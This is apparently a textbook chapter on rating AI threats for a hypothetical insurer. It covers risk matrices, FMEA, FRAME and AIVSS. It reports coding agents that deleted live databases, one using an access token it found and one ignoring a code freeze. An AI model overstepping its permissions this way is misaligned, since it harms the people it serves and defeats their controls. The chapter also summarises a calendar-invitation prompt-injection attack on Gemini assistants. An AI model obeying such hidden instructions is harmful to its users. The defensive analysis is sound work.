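*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), the calendar-invitation study mentioned earlier, applied a version of this method to Google's Gemini assistants. It assessed the risk to people who use them on the web, on phones and through Google Assistant. The attacker sends an e-mail or calendar invitation, or shares a file, with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim asks about meetings or messages, the assistant reads the title and may follow the instructions. In several of the attacks, it followed them only after the victim had thanked it.

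The researchers attacked their own accounts and assessed 14 threats. They demonstrated most of these threats themselves. For disinformation, they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration. They argued that attacks they had shown could be extended to phishing and to a worm, which spreads itself from one user to the next.

For each threat, Nassi and colleagues scored six factors from 0 to 3 and took the average as its likelihood. They reversed the vehicle scale, so that 3 means easiest, and added a factor for how much the victim has to do. The table shows the scores that almost all the threats shared, and the scores the researchers gave after assuming certain defences were in use.

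| Factor | Scores 3 if the attack needs | Scores 0 if the attack needs | Original score | With assumed defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Restricted tools, such as commercial spyware | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | Little understanding of computers | A group of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunity | No particular moment | A chance that comes about once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | Details of how the assistant works inside | 2 | 0 |
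| Preparation time | Less than a day | Several months | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | No action by the victim | Extensive action by the victim | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 2.50 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and 13 of the 14 threats reached that level. Phishing was only "likely", because the victim has to type in their own details. Nassi and colleagues then rated each threat's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, and looked up the combination of likelihood and impact in a risk matrix.

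| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Risk with assumed defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows at home, stealing e-mails, spreading a worm | Very likely | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Likely | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings | Very likely | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user | Very likely | Moderate | High | Low |
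| Spam, deleting or adding events, downloading a file | Very likely | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Very likely | Negligible | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 threats (71%) therefore rated high or above. The paper gives 73%, perhaps because its authors counted the video attack twice, once by invitation and once by e-mail. They also describe the impact of disinformation as minor in one place and negligible in another. Under their matrix, a minor impact would make disinformation a medium risk, but the count would still be ten.

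Almost all the threats had the same likelihood, so impact alone decided their order. The likelihood scores still support the researchers' main argument that attacking a commercial assistant did not require a specialist or expensive equipment. But "very likely" here means easy to attempt, and none of the six factors measures how often an attempt works or how many people want to try it.

Averaging also has a weakness, because lacking a single requirement can stop an attacker completely. An attack that required secret details of the assistant's design but was as easy as possible in every other way would still score 15 / 6 = 2.5, and so would count as very likely.

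Small changes in the scores can alter the ratings. If the researchers had judged that the attacks needed an expert, the average would have fallen from 2.50 to 2.33, just inside the "likely" band. No threat would then have been rated critical, although the same ten would still have been rated high or above. The share of threats rated high or above is therefore a more robust result than the four critical ratings.

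The lower ratings in the last column are less reliable. Nassi and colleagues' calculation assumes defences that they proposed themselves, although their abstract refers to deployed mitigations. They judged that an attacker facing these defences would need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months. These are estimates, not test results. The average of 1.17 is also just below the boundary of 1.2 between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". One more point on any factor, for example because the attack took weeks instead of months, would return six threats to high.

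After the researchers reported the attacks in February 2025, Google introduced its own defences, including asking users to confirm sensitive actions, checking links and filtering out malicious instructions. Google says in a reply included in the paper that it reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that the defences were robust, but it gives no success rates. The researchers' new ratings do not measure these defences, so the drop to medium or below is not evidence of how well they worked.

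The insurer could rate its planned e-mail assistant in the same way. To attack it, a claimant would need only a laptop, a public e-mail address and some skill, and the assistant would read the message without anyone's help. The ratings average 17 / 6, or about 2.8. Editing a photograph on a phone would score 3. Both are "very likely", so the insurer can't tell from the ratings which will happen more often. The ratings also leave out what the attacker would gain.

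For fraud that people may already be committing, the insurer can count cases instead. Random sampling works here because real claims include any that fraudsters chose to file. If investigators check 1,000 randomly chosen paid claims and find no edited photographs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of paid claims that contain them. If the insurer pays nearly all its claims, that could still mean 600 frauds a year, worth about €540,000. If the investigators recognise only half of all edited photographs, the bound doubles. The check covers only past claims, and a fraud ring that finds a new trick could push the rate above the bound within weeks.

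## Estimating how much harm an error would do

Severity depends on what the output triggers. At the same error rate, a photo app would only misfile a few holiday photos, while the insurer's system could cost some customers €900 each. A developer therefore has to trace the consequences of each kind of wrong output until they affect a person.

Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* compares a system that allocates restaurant tables with one that informs parole hearings. An unhappy diner can ask for another table or go elsewhere, but a prisoner has little choice and finds it harder to contest the decision. Google uses the comparison to work out how much explanation people need, but it is just as useful for judging severity, because an error does more harm when the person affected can't easily avoid or reverse it.

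### Following a wrong output to the person affected

The same error can do different amounts of harm depending on how the model's output is used. Suppose the insurer's model classifies bent suspension as a scratch and estimates the repair at €150. If staff check every estimate, they lose a few minutes correcting it. If the system pays automatically, the claimant receives far too little, and if he keeps driving the car, he may crash into people who have never dealt with the insurer.

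For each wrong action, the team records who is harmed, how many people and how badly, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how soon somebody notices. The table shows this for the insurer, with invented amounts.

| Wrong action | Who suffers each time | How badly | Can anyone undo it? | Who notices, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a valid claim | One claimant | About €900, and perhaps weeks without a car | The money, yes; the lost weeks, no | The claimant at once; the insurer only if he complains |
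| Payment of a false claim | The insurer | About €900 | Rarely | Perhaps nobody |
| Bent suspension priced as a scratch | The driver, passengers and other road users | Anything from a second repair bill to death | Not an injury or death | A mechanic at the next service, or the driver in a crash |
| Payment to a thief's account | One customer, until the insurer pays again | Up to €2,000 | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | The customer, within days |
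| Leak of the claims archive | Every customer in it | Anything from unwanted calls to burglary | No | Possibly nobody for months |

The last column matters because a model goes on making a mistake until someone stops it:

total harm = harm per case × cases per day × days until someone stops it

Suppose that an update makes the model refuse every claim for a dark green car, and that such claims are 2% of the total, or about 11 a day. Customers lose about €69,000 if staff notice within a week, and almost €890,000 if it takes them 90 days.

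Whether anyone can undo a harm depends partly on the victim's circumstances. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks kinds of harm by reversibility and treats most financial harm as recoverable through compensation, jobs or aid, but says it can last longer when a system repeatedly shuts people out. A claimant with savings can repair his car and dispute the €900 later, but one without savings may be unable to get to work in the meantime.

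The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), documents each of these steps. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount within a week.

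Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides still could not agree on a refund. Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were lower than the C$880 claimed, mainly because a reduced fare would also have carried taxes and charges.

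The harm in the Air Canada case was small and mostly reversible, but reversing it took 15 months and a legal claim. The decision does not record how many other customers received the same answer and gave up. Because the airline never explained how its chatbot worked, the case is poor evidence about language models in particular. It is better evidence that a mistake can do harm even when the correct information is a click away.

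### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in older industries have scales for estimating how much harm an error would do. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take one part or step at a time, list the ways it could fail, and trace each failure's causes and effects. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), the method comes from a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

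*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies it to models that help doctors. Each failure gets three scores:

- Severity runs from "no effect" to "catastrophic".
- Occurrence runs from a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases to one in more than 5%.
- Detection runs from a chance of less than one in 10,000 that nobody notices the failure to a chance of more than one in five. A higher score means that the failure is harder to spot.

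In one example, a model finds lesions in a cancer patient's scan, and one possible failure scores 8 for severity and 10 for detection. These scores mean that the error could do serious harm and staff would probably not notice it.

The detection score is useful for machine learning because a wrong output often looks just like a right one. But its top band is so wide that a wrongful refusal the insurer misses three times in four would get the same score as a false payment it almost never spots. The severity score also requires the team to choose whose outcome counts. The choice is obvious in a hospital, but a team at the insurer that thought only of the company could record a wrongful refusal as having no effect.

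FMEA starts from failures of individual parts, so it can miss harm that occurs when every part works as designed. For example, the insurer's €2,000 limit and its claim form could both work correctly while a claimant splits one large claim into two small ones. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, makes this criticism of FMEA in a review of car safety standards, and adds that engineers developed the method when most systems were mechanical and most failures were random breakdowns. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* describes FMEA as unable to detect complex ethical failures of a whole system.

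One suggested remedy is to supplement failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control and examines how the parts of a system, including people, could interact unsafely. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes the two methods as complementary. It found no earlier studies of what machine learning practitioners thought of using FMEA for social and ethical risks, so the case for applying it to those risks was largely theoretical.

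### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronic systems, rates each hazard on three other scales. According to Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, severity runs from S0 (no injuries), through light and severe injuries, to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how much of its life the vehicle spends in situations where the hazard can arise. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how easily the driver or others nearby could react in time to avoid the harm.

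A table in the standard turns these ratings into a safety level. The lowest result, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough. Levels A to D are above it, and D has the strictest requirements.

Controllability makes a large difference in one of NHTSA's examples. A driver leaves a motorway on a sharply curved exit with adaptive cruise control on. The radar cannot detect vehicles far enough round the bend, so the car may fail to slow down and may hit the vehicle in front. The severity is S3 and the exposure E2. The standard's examples treat the loss of a driver-assistance function as easy to control (C0 or C1), so this potentially fatal hazard is rated QM. If analysts had judged it difficult to control (C3), it would have been rated level B.

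NHTSA could not tell what evidence supported the low controllability rating, and pointed to problems in aviation when pilots share control with automation. It also noted that the standard takes the worst driving situation for each hazard, so the final level might be higher. When analysts have no valid statistics on exposure or controllability, NHTSA considers using severity alone the most cautious approach.

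The insurer's nearest equivalent to controllability is the right to appeal. A wrong refusal does less harm if the claimant can easily get it overturned. But the insurer could make the same mistake as the analysts in the example if it assumed that everyone with a valid claim would appeal.

The car scale leaves out most of what could go wrong at the insurer. It measures only injuries, so every wrongful refusal would rate S0, however many there were. It also covers only malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that contains these ratings, excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. A model that misjudges 2% of photographs, as its makers expected from tests, has not malfunctioned in this sense. The car industry covers such hazards in a separate standard, ISO 21448.

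### Comparing different kinds of harm

Some newer scales define each level of severity using several kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five levels. The middle level, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties, a direct financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. It also covers widespread discrimination and rights violations that affect thousands.

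Such a scale lets the insurer record leaked addresses and unfair refusals, which the car ratings don't cover. The problem is that it treats harms on the same level as equal. If wrongful refusals cost customers €2.7 million a year, the insurer would rate them the same as a crash that killed several people. A team may have good reasons to disagree with that rating, so it is better to keep the kinds of harm in separate columns than to rely on one number.

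A team also has to state where each level begins. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a written safety argument from Google DeepMind for giving no formal definition of "severe harm" and no thresholds. The reviewers would have expected something like the patient outcomes used in medical safety cases or the injury scales used in automotive ones. Another DeepMind paper reserves the term for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and excludes a self-driving car crash because fatal crashes already happen regularly. By that definition, nothing the insurer's system could do would count as severe harm, even causing a customer's death.

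### When one model repeats the same mistake

Suppose fifty human assessors and one model each refuse 2% of valid claims. The number of errors is the same, but their pattern probably differs. One assessor may be suspicious of photographs taken at night and another of old cars, so a customer's chance of being refused depends on who assesses the claim. The model treats similar photographs the same way, so a customer whose car it misjudges is likely to have the same trouble with the next claim.

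An appeal works better when the second decision's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose 4,000 claimants are wrongly refused and all of them appeal. A second assessor whose errors were independent of the first's would repeat only 2% of the wrongful refusals, or 80. If the insurer ran the same photographs through the same model, it would repeat all 4,000. Human assessors are not fully independent either, since they read the same manual and find the same photographs difficult, so they would repeat more than 80. The insurer can measure how many by having a second assessor judge a sample without seeing the first decision.

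An error does more harm when many organisations use the same model. If five employers each wrongly reject a tenth of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will reject about one good applicant in 100,000, but if they share a model, all five will reject the same one in ten. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that sharing is common because few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems.

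Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one of them alone. When employers judge separately, one may hire a good applicant whom another has overlooked, but if they share an algorithm, they all overlook the same person. The result does not depend on an unusual shock or a faulty update.

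How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether systems built on the same pre-trained model give the same people bad outcomes, and found mixed results. How developers adapted the model made a significant difference, so two insurers that start from the same public image model will not necessarily refuse the same customers.

Buying models from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training data is one possible reason.

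That correlation probably overstates how much the models think alike, because some events surprise everyone. Two forecasters who gave every question a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if caution were all they had in common. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data, and forecasting is a very different task from judging dents. An insurer that plans to use a second company's model for appeals should still test whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model before counting it as a second opinion.

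Repeated errors can also be easier to correct. If staff discover that the model underestimates damage on dark green cars, they can correct the model once, whereas they would have to retrain fifty assessors one by one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites another benefit from a study of matching markets, such as hiring. Shared evaluations can help applicants identify realistic options, although they make outcomes more uncertain for those already at high risk.

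### What an agent could do with its tools

An agent might take any action its tools allow, so tracing every possible error is impractical. David C's simpler rule for prompt injection is to treat the impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

The same model can do much more harm in one design than in another, depending on which data it can access. Suppose the insurer's planned e-mail assistant requests payments within the limits suggested earlier. An attacker who controlled it could take €1 million a day in 500 payments of €2,000, or €2 million over an unmonitored weekend. He could also copy every customer's address if the assistant can search the whole claims archive, but would get only one file if its access is limited to the claimant who sent the e-mail.

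The rule doesn't depend on how difficult the injection is, which is an advantage when estimating severity. The team can work out the figure from the permissions, and it stays valid when someone discovers a better attack.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's own mistakes. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, the outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted the company and its customers.

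Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of the deletion from Railway, the company that hosted the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While working on an unrelated problem, it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent used it to send a deletion command, which Railway's system carried out at once. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

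The OECD summary lists significant data loss and the deletion of all backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes months of data as wiped out. Railway later reported that it had recovered everything. The backups had only appeared to be missing, and the company also kept copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway has an interest in reporting a good outcome, but Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore the outage. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs.

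PocketOS could not have found this danger by listing only the tools it meant the agent to use, because the agent could also access a token it was not meant to use. To apply David C's rule properly, a team has to include every password, file and account the agent can access.

Written instructions are also a weak limit on how much harm an error can do. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit when it reportedly wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent was still able to make them.

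### Whose harm the insurer counts

Suppose now that the insurer's system wrongly refuses 2% of claims. This is a separate assumption from the 2% of bad estimates in the earlier example, most of which staff corrected. Out of 200,000 claims a year, 4,000 are wrongly refused. If claimants get a quarter of these decisions corrected on appeal, 3,000 remain, and at an average of €900 the claimants lose

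3,000 × €900 = €2.7 million a year

This loss appears in the insurer's accounts only as lower spending on claims, so the mistake looks like good performance. If the insurer counted only the 1,000 successful appeals as errors, it would estimate a wrongful refusal rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

The insurer could also choose a worse system if it relied on its accounts. Suppose a stricter check would stop 500 false claims but wrongly refuse another 1,000 valid ones, and nobody would correct those refusals. Spending on claims would fall by €1.35 million, but two-thirds of that saving would be money the insurer owed to honest customers.

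Adding up everybody's gains and losses does not capture the harm, because each wrongful refusal leaves €900 with the insurer instead of the claimant and the total comes to zero. If the insurer had two million customers and passed on its full saving, each would pay €1.35 less a year, but 3,000 of them would have lost €900 each. People buy insurance to avoid that exchange. Knock-on losses, such as missed work, do not cancel out.

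*AI Harmonics* (2025) gives each affected group its own severity value, so that one group's gain doesn't offset another's loss. The insurer could score severity separately for itself, its claimants, the people whose details it stores and other road users. It would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, and the threat model should record who made that decision.

Separate entries can also reveal harm to a small group, such as the owners of rare cars. If the system wrongly refused a tenth of their 4,000 claims a year, those 400 refusals would be a tenth of the total, but the owners would face five times the average risk. Most would have no way of knowing this because they see only their own refusals. Anyone rechecking a sample of refusals should therefore include extra cases from small groups, whether or not the claimants have complained.

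## Ranking the threats

The insurer now has rough estimates of how often each threat will occur and how much harm it would do. It cannot deal with every threat at once, so it has to rank them. It could do this by expected loss, with a risk matrix, or by how much harm a single occurrence would do. These methods can produce very different rankings from the same estimates.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average harm a threat does per year, taken over many years:

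expected loss = occurrences per year × harm per occurrence

The insurer's figures here are again invented. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of copying the claims archive, and a theft would cost customers €8 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × €8 million, or €160,000 a year, although the actual loss in any one year would be either nothing or €8 million.

Fraud happens more regularly. Suppose claimants submit 2,000 edited photographs a year and 40% of them succeed. Suppose also that each success costs the insurer €600 on average, which is less than the usual €900 payment because some edits only exaggerate real damage. The expected loss is

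2,000 × 0.4 × €600 = €480,000 a year

Wrongful refusals, which cost claimants an estimated €2.7 million a year, rank well above both.

Because expected loss is an amount of money, the insurer can add up the losses from several threats or compare one with the price of a defence. But every mistake in the estimates affects the result. If the insurer has underestimated the number of edited photographs by a factor of ten, its expected loss from fraud is too low by the same factor.

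### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many teams use a risk matrix to avoid precise figures. They choose a band for likelihood and a band for severity, then look up the rating for that pair. In the matrix below, each band is roughly ten times the one before it. The team multiplies the two band numbers to get a score from 1 to 16.

| Band | Chance per year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
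| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below €10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | 10% or more | €1 million to €10 million |

A threat with a 9% chance of costing €9 million falls in band 3 for likelihood and band 4 for cost, so it scores 12. Its expected loss is €810,000. A threat with an 11% chance of costing €1.1 million falls in band 4 for both and scores 16, but its expected loss is only €121,000. The matrix therefore ranks the second threat higher, although the first has almost seven times the expected loss.

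This happens because bands exaggerate some differences and hide others. Chances of 9% and 11% fall into different bands, while losses of €1.1 million and €9 million fall into the same one.

Multiplying the band numbers can make the reversal worse. A 0.9% chance of losing €9 million has an expected loss of €81,000 and scores 8, while a 1.1% chance of losing €110,000 has an expected loss of only €1,210 but scores 9. Adding the band numbers would follow expected loss more closely, because each step up in either band means about ten times the expected loss. These two threats would then tie on 6, but adding would not correct the earlier example, where the totals would be 7 and 8.

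In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed such faults mathematically. National and international standards had encouraged organisations to use risk matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to road building, but he found little rigorous research on whether the matrices improved decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

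Cox also worked out when a matrix can agree with a ranking by numbers, in a theorem that Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. At a minimum, every threat in the top category must have a higher expected loss than every threat in the bottom one. In the matrix above, the cell for bands 3 and 4 covers expected losses from €10,000 to €1 million, while the cell for band 4 in both covers €100,000 to €10 million. Neighbouring cells overlap like this, so a designer who colours the cells red, amber and green has to keep amber between red and green. Even then, the colours cannot show which of two amber threats is worse.

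Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, still defends matrices because he finds that they keep a workshop on track, make priorities more consistent and present complicated data simply. He accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them. In a separate reply to the critics, he agrees with most of their findings but argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs does not show how it performs in practice.

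Better inputs would not have prevented the reversals above, because the chances and losses in those examples were exact. But a team with exact figures does not need a matrix, and Talbot's defence is stronger when the figures are vague. If the insurer knows only that a chance is between 3% and 30%, it does not matter whether the matrix separates 9% from 11%. The insurer would still do better to write down the range, because a single band hides that the chance might belong in either of two bands.

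### Letting impact set the priority

Microsoft argued in 2026 that multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for AI systems used on a massive scale. It advises teams to set priorities by impact, so that severe risks get attention however rare, and to use likelihood to choose the response. Staff may be able to escalate rare but severe failures and review them case by case, while frequent failures need automated controls. Every threat needs a response plan, even if the team considers it unlikely.

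The insurer could prepare for a stolen archive with a plan that names who will investigate the theft and who will warn customers. Edited photographs arrive too often to handle this way, so the insurer would need software to check every claim.

Microsoft's main reason is that one-in-a-million failures can happen thousands of times a day. Suppose a service handles 2 billion interactions a day, and one in a million causes €50 of harm. The expected loss per interaction is €0.00005, but there are 2,000 failures a day, costing €100,000, or €36.5 million a year. The loss per interaction looks negligible only because it leaves out the number of interactions. Expected loss per year includes that number, so this argument is a reason to count frequency properly, not to stop multiplying probability by harm.

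Microsoft's advice is more persuasive when the team has little idea how likely a threat is. The insurer might be wrong by a factor of 100 about the chance that a stranger will take over its planned e-mail assistant. It can estimate the possible loss much better, because the payment limits cap the loss at €2 million over an unmonitored weekend. Multiplying the likelihood by the loss gives a figure as unreliable as the guess about likelihood.

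Microsoft also warns that multiplication gives teams false comfort and creates pressure to dismiss severe risks as unlikely. It offers no evidence of how often this happens, but a manager who wants to launch the assistant can halve its expected loss by halving a probability that nobody can check. Understating the size of the possible loss would be harder, because the daily payment limit is a known figure, €1 million.

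Expected loss is also a poor guide to catastrophes. Suppose the insurer has €50 million in reserves and faces a 0.1% annual chance of losing €500 million. The expected loss is €500,000 a year, about the same as for edited photographs. Fraud would reduce the insurer's profits every year, but a €500 million loss would bankrupt it, leaving no later years over which the loss could average out.

Ranking threats by severity alone also causes problems, because a team with some imagination can find a route to disaster in almost any system. A meteorite hitting the data centre would deserve as much attention as the theft of the archive. A wrongful refusal, which costs €900, would come near the bottom of the list, even though wrongful refusals together cost people more than any other threat whose harm the insurer has priced.

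A reasonable compromise is to require a plan for every threat above a set severity, however unlikely, and to rank the others by expected loss. The insurer could set the threshold at any death or severe injury, or any single loss above €5 million. It should do this before rating any threats, so that nobody can move the threshold to exclude an inconvenient one.

### FRAME, an automated ranking of attacks

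Teams that lack expertise in machine learning attacks may want software to do the ranking. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a program for this. A language model rewords 33 questions to suit the system, and someone who knows the system answers them. The answers concern one kind of attacker at a time, such as an employee or a customer. The program then scores a long list of possible attacks.

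The program first calculates feasibility. Each attack depends on certain conditions, such as being able to submit inputs or to find data like the training data. Each answer is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a condition is met, and the program multiplies the relevant scores to get a raw feasibility *F*. If an essential condition is not met at all, *F* is zero. This avoids the weakness of the Gemini assessment, which averaged its factors.

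The program then rescales the logarithm of *F*:

*N* = (log *F* − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log *F* among all attacks on that system. The program first adds a tiny constant to *F*, because zero has no logarithm. It calculates *N* separately for digital attacks, such as editing a file, and physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a car.

The next ingredient is how often similar attacks have succeeded in published experiments. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to collect success rates from papers published since 2010 at leading conferences and in leading journals. If some of these experiments match the attack and the system exactly, the program uses only those. Otherwise it also includes looser matches, giving them less weight. Multiplying feasibility by the success rate *R* gives a likelihood for each way of carrying out the attack,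 and the program combines the two:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *N*<sub>digital</sub> *R*<sub>digital</sub>) × (1 − *N*<sub>physical</sub> *R*<sub>physical</sub>)

Finally, the program multiplies *L* by an impact *I*, based on 11 of the questions, and by 10:

score = 10 × *L* × *I*, up to a maximum of 10

Suppose a claimant could edit a photograph (feasibility 0.9, success rate 70%) or paint a false dent on the car (feasibility 0.5, success rate 40%). The likelihoods are 0.63 and 0.2, so *L* is 1 − 0.37 × 0.8, or about 0.70. With an impact of 0.8, the attack scores about 5.6. Separate rules set the score to zero if the attacker cannot get information the attack needs, for example when the attack relies on the model's output scores but the system shows only decisions.

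### What FRAME's scores mean

The impact formula, as printed, does the opposite of what the text describes. It is

*I* = (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>) × …

where each *s* is the severity of one kind of harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Shapira and colleagues write that the impact rises with the number of harms and their severity, but this product falls with both. An attack with a single harm of severity 0.9 would have an impact of 0.1, and one with a harm of severity 1 would score zero.

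The formula is probably a misprint. Subtracting the product from 1 would make the impact behave as the text describes, and the published scores fit that version. The same attack scored 7.48 on two systems and 5.984, exactly 80% of 7.48, on two others. The difference makes sense if the attack does a single kind of harm, which the owners of the first two systems rated 1 and the owners of the others rated 0.8. Under the printed formula, a harm rated 1 would have given a score of zero. One of the paper's charts also pairs the highest scores for one system with the wrong attacks. Anyone who reuses the method should still check its software first, because the printed formula would rank the most harmful attacks last.

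Because the scores are rescaled, the most feasible attack on a system always gets *N* = 1, even if it is extremely difficult, and the least feasible gets 0. If the insurer introduced a defence that halved the raw feasibility of every attack, the scores would hardly change. The insurer could therefore use the scores to rank attacks on one system for one kind of attacker, but not to show that its image model is safer than its e-mail assistant. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless compare scores between systems, for example when they contrast the privacy risks of an e-mail filter with those of a model that ranks product reviews.

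None of the 33 questions is about what the attacker would gain. The paper acknowledges that attackers have different objectives, but two people with the same access and knowledge would get the same score even if only one had any reason to attack. The likelihood in FRAME therefore describes how likely an attempt is to succeed, not how many people will make one, so the insurer would have to estimate the number of attempts separately to get an expected loss.

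The success rates are also less certain than they look. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the automatically collected records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. The records come from papers that describe attacks, and researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, so the records are more useful to the insurer for its photographs than for its planned assistant.

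FRAME can also rescore attacks after developers retrain a model to resist them. The program multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against retrained models. But the old score already includes the original success rate, so this counts success twice. Suppose retraining cuts the success rate of a purely digital attack from 80% to 30%. The score should fall to 37.5% of its old value, but under FRAME it would fall to 30% of that value.

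Shapira and colleagues tested the program on six systems, including an e-mail filter, a traffic controller for mobile networks and a model that ranks product images. Developers and researchers who worked closely with each system answered the questions, then said whether they agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three specialists in machine learning attacks also discussed each ranking and rated its accuracy, giving scores from 8 to 10 out of 10, with an average of 9.

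This is weak evidence that the ranking is correct. The specialists saw the program's answers before giving their opinion, and they worked as a group, so the test does not show whether they would have chosen the same order independently. The paper also does not compare FRAME with a simpler method. In five of the six systems, FRAME's top attack was one where the attacker keeps altering an input and watching the system's decisions, so a reviewer who always put that attack first would have matched FRAME's top choice in those five without answering any questions.

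A stronger test would have each specialist rank the attacks alone, before seeing the scores, and then measure the agreement. The specialists did improve the method in one way, by suggesting a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may catch an attacker who needs many.

### Scores for vulnerabilities in AI agents

Security staff often have to rank individual flaws rather than whole categories of attack. For ordinary software they commonly use CVSS, which gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. OWASP has built an extension of CVSS for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and published version 0.8 in March 2026. In mid-2026 Spektion, a security vendor, described AIVSS as still in its early stages.

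AIVSS rests on the idea that a flaw does more harm in an agent that can act on it. An attacker who exploits SQL injection in a reporting tool may be able to read a database. If the flaw is in an agent, OWASP suggests, the agent might also interpret the data and e-mail it to a competitor. The calculation starts from the CVSS score *B* and adds an uplift:

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

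The assessor rates ten characteristics of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, and *F* is the sum of the ratings. The characteristics include how freely the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions and whether it can change its own instructions or code. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. *M* is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

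Suppose a flaw in the insurer's planned e-mail assistant has a CVSS score of 6.0, the ten ratings add up to 5, and researchers have published a demonstration. The uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94, which raises the score to 7.9. OWASP uses the same bands as CVSS, so the flaw moves from medium (4.0 to 6.9) to high (7.0 to 8.9). Strong defences would bring the score down to 5.3.

Because the uplift depends on the agent's design, it can help a team choose a remedy. If the uplift is much larger than the original score, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the technical flaw. For the insurer's assistant, that could mean letting it read only the sender's file or requiring a person to approve each payment.

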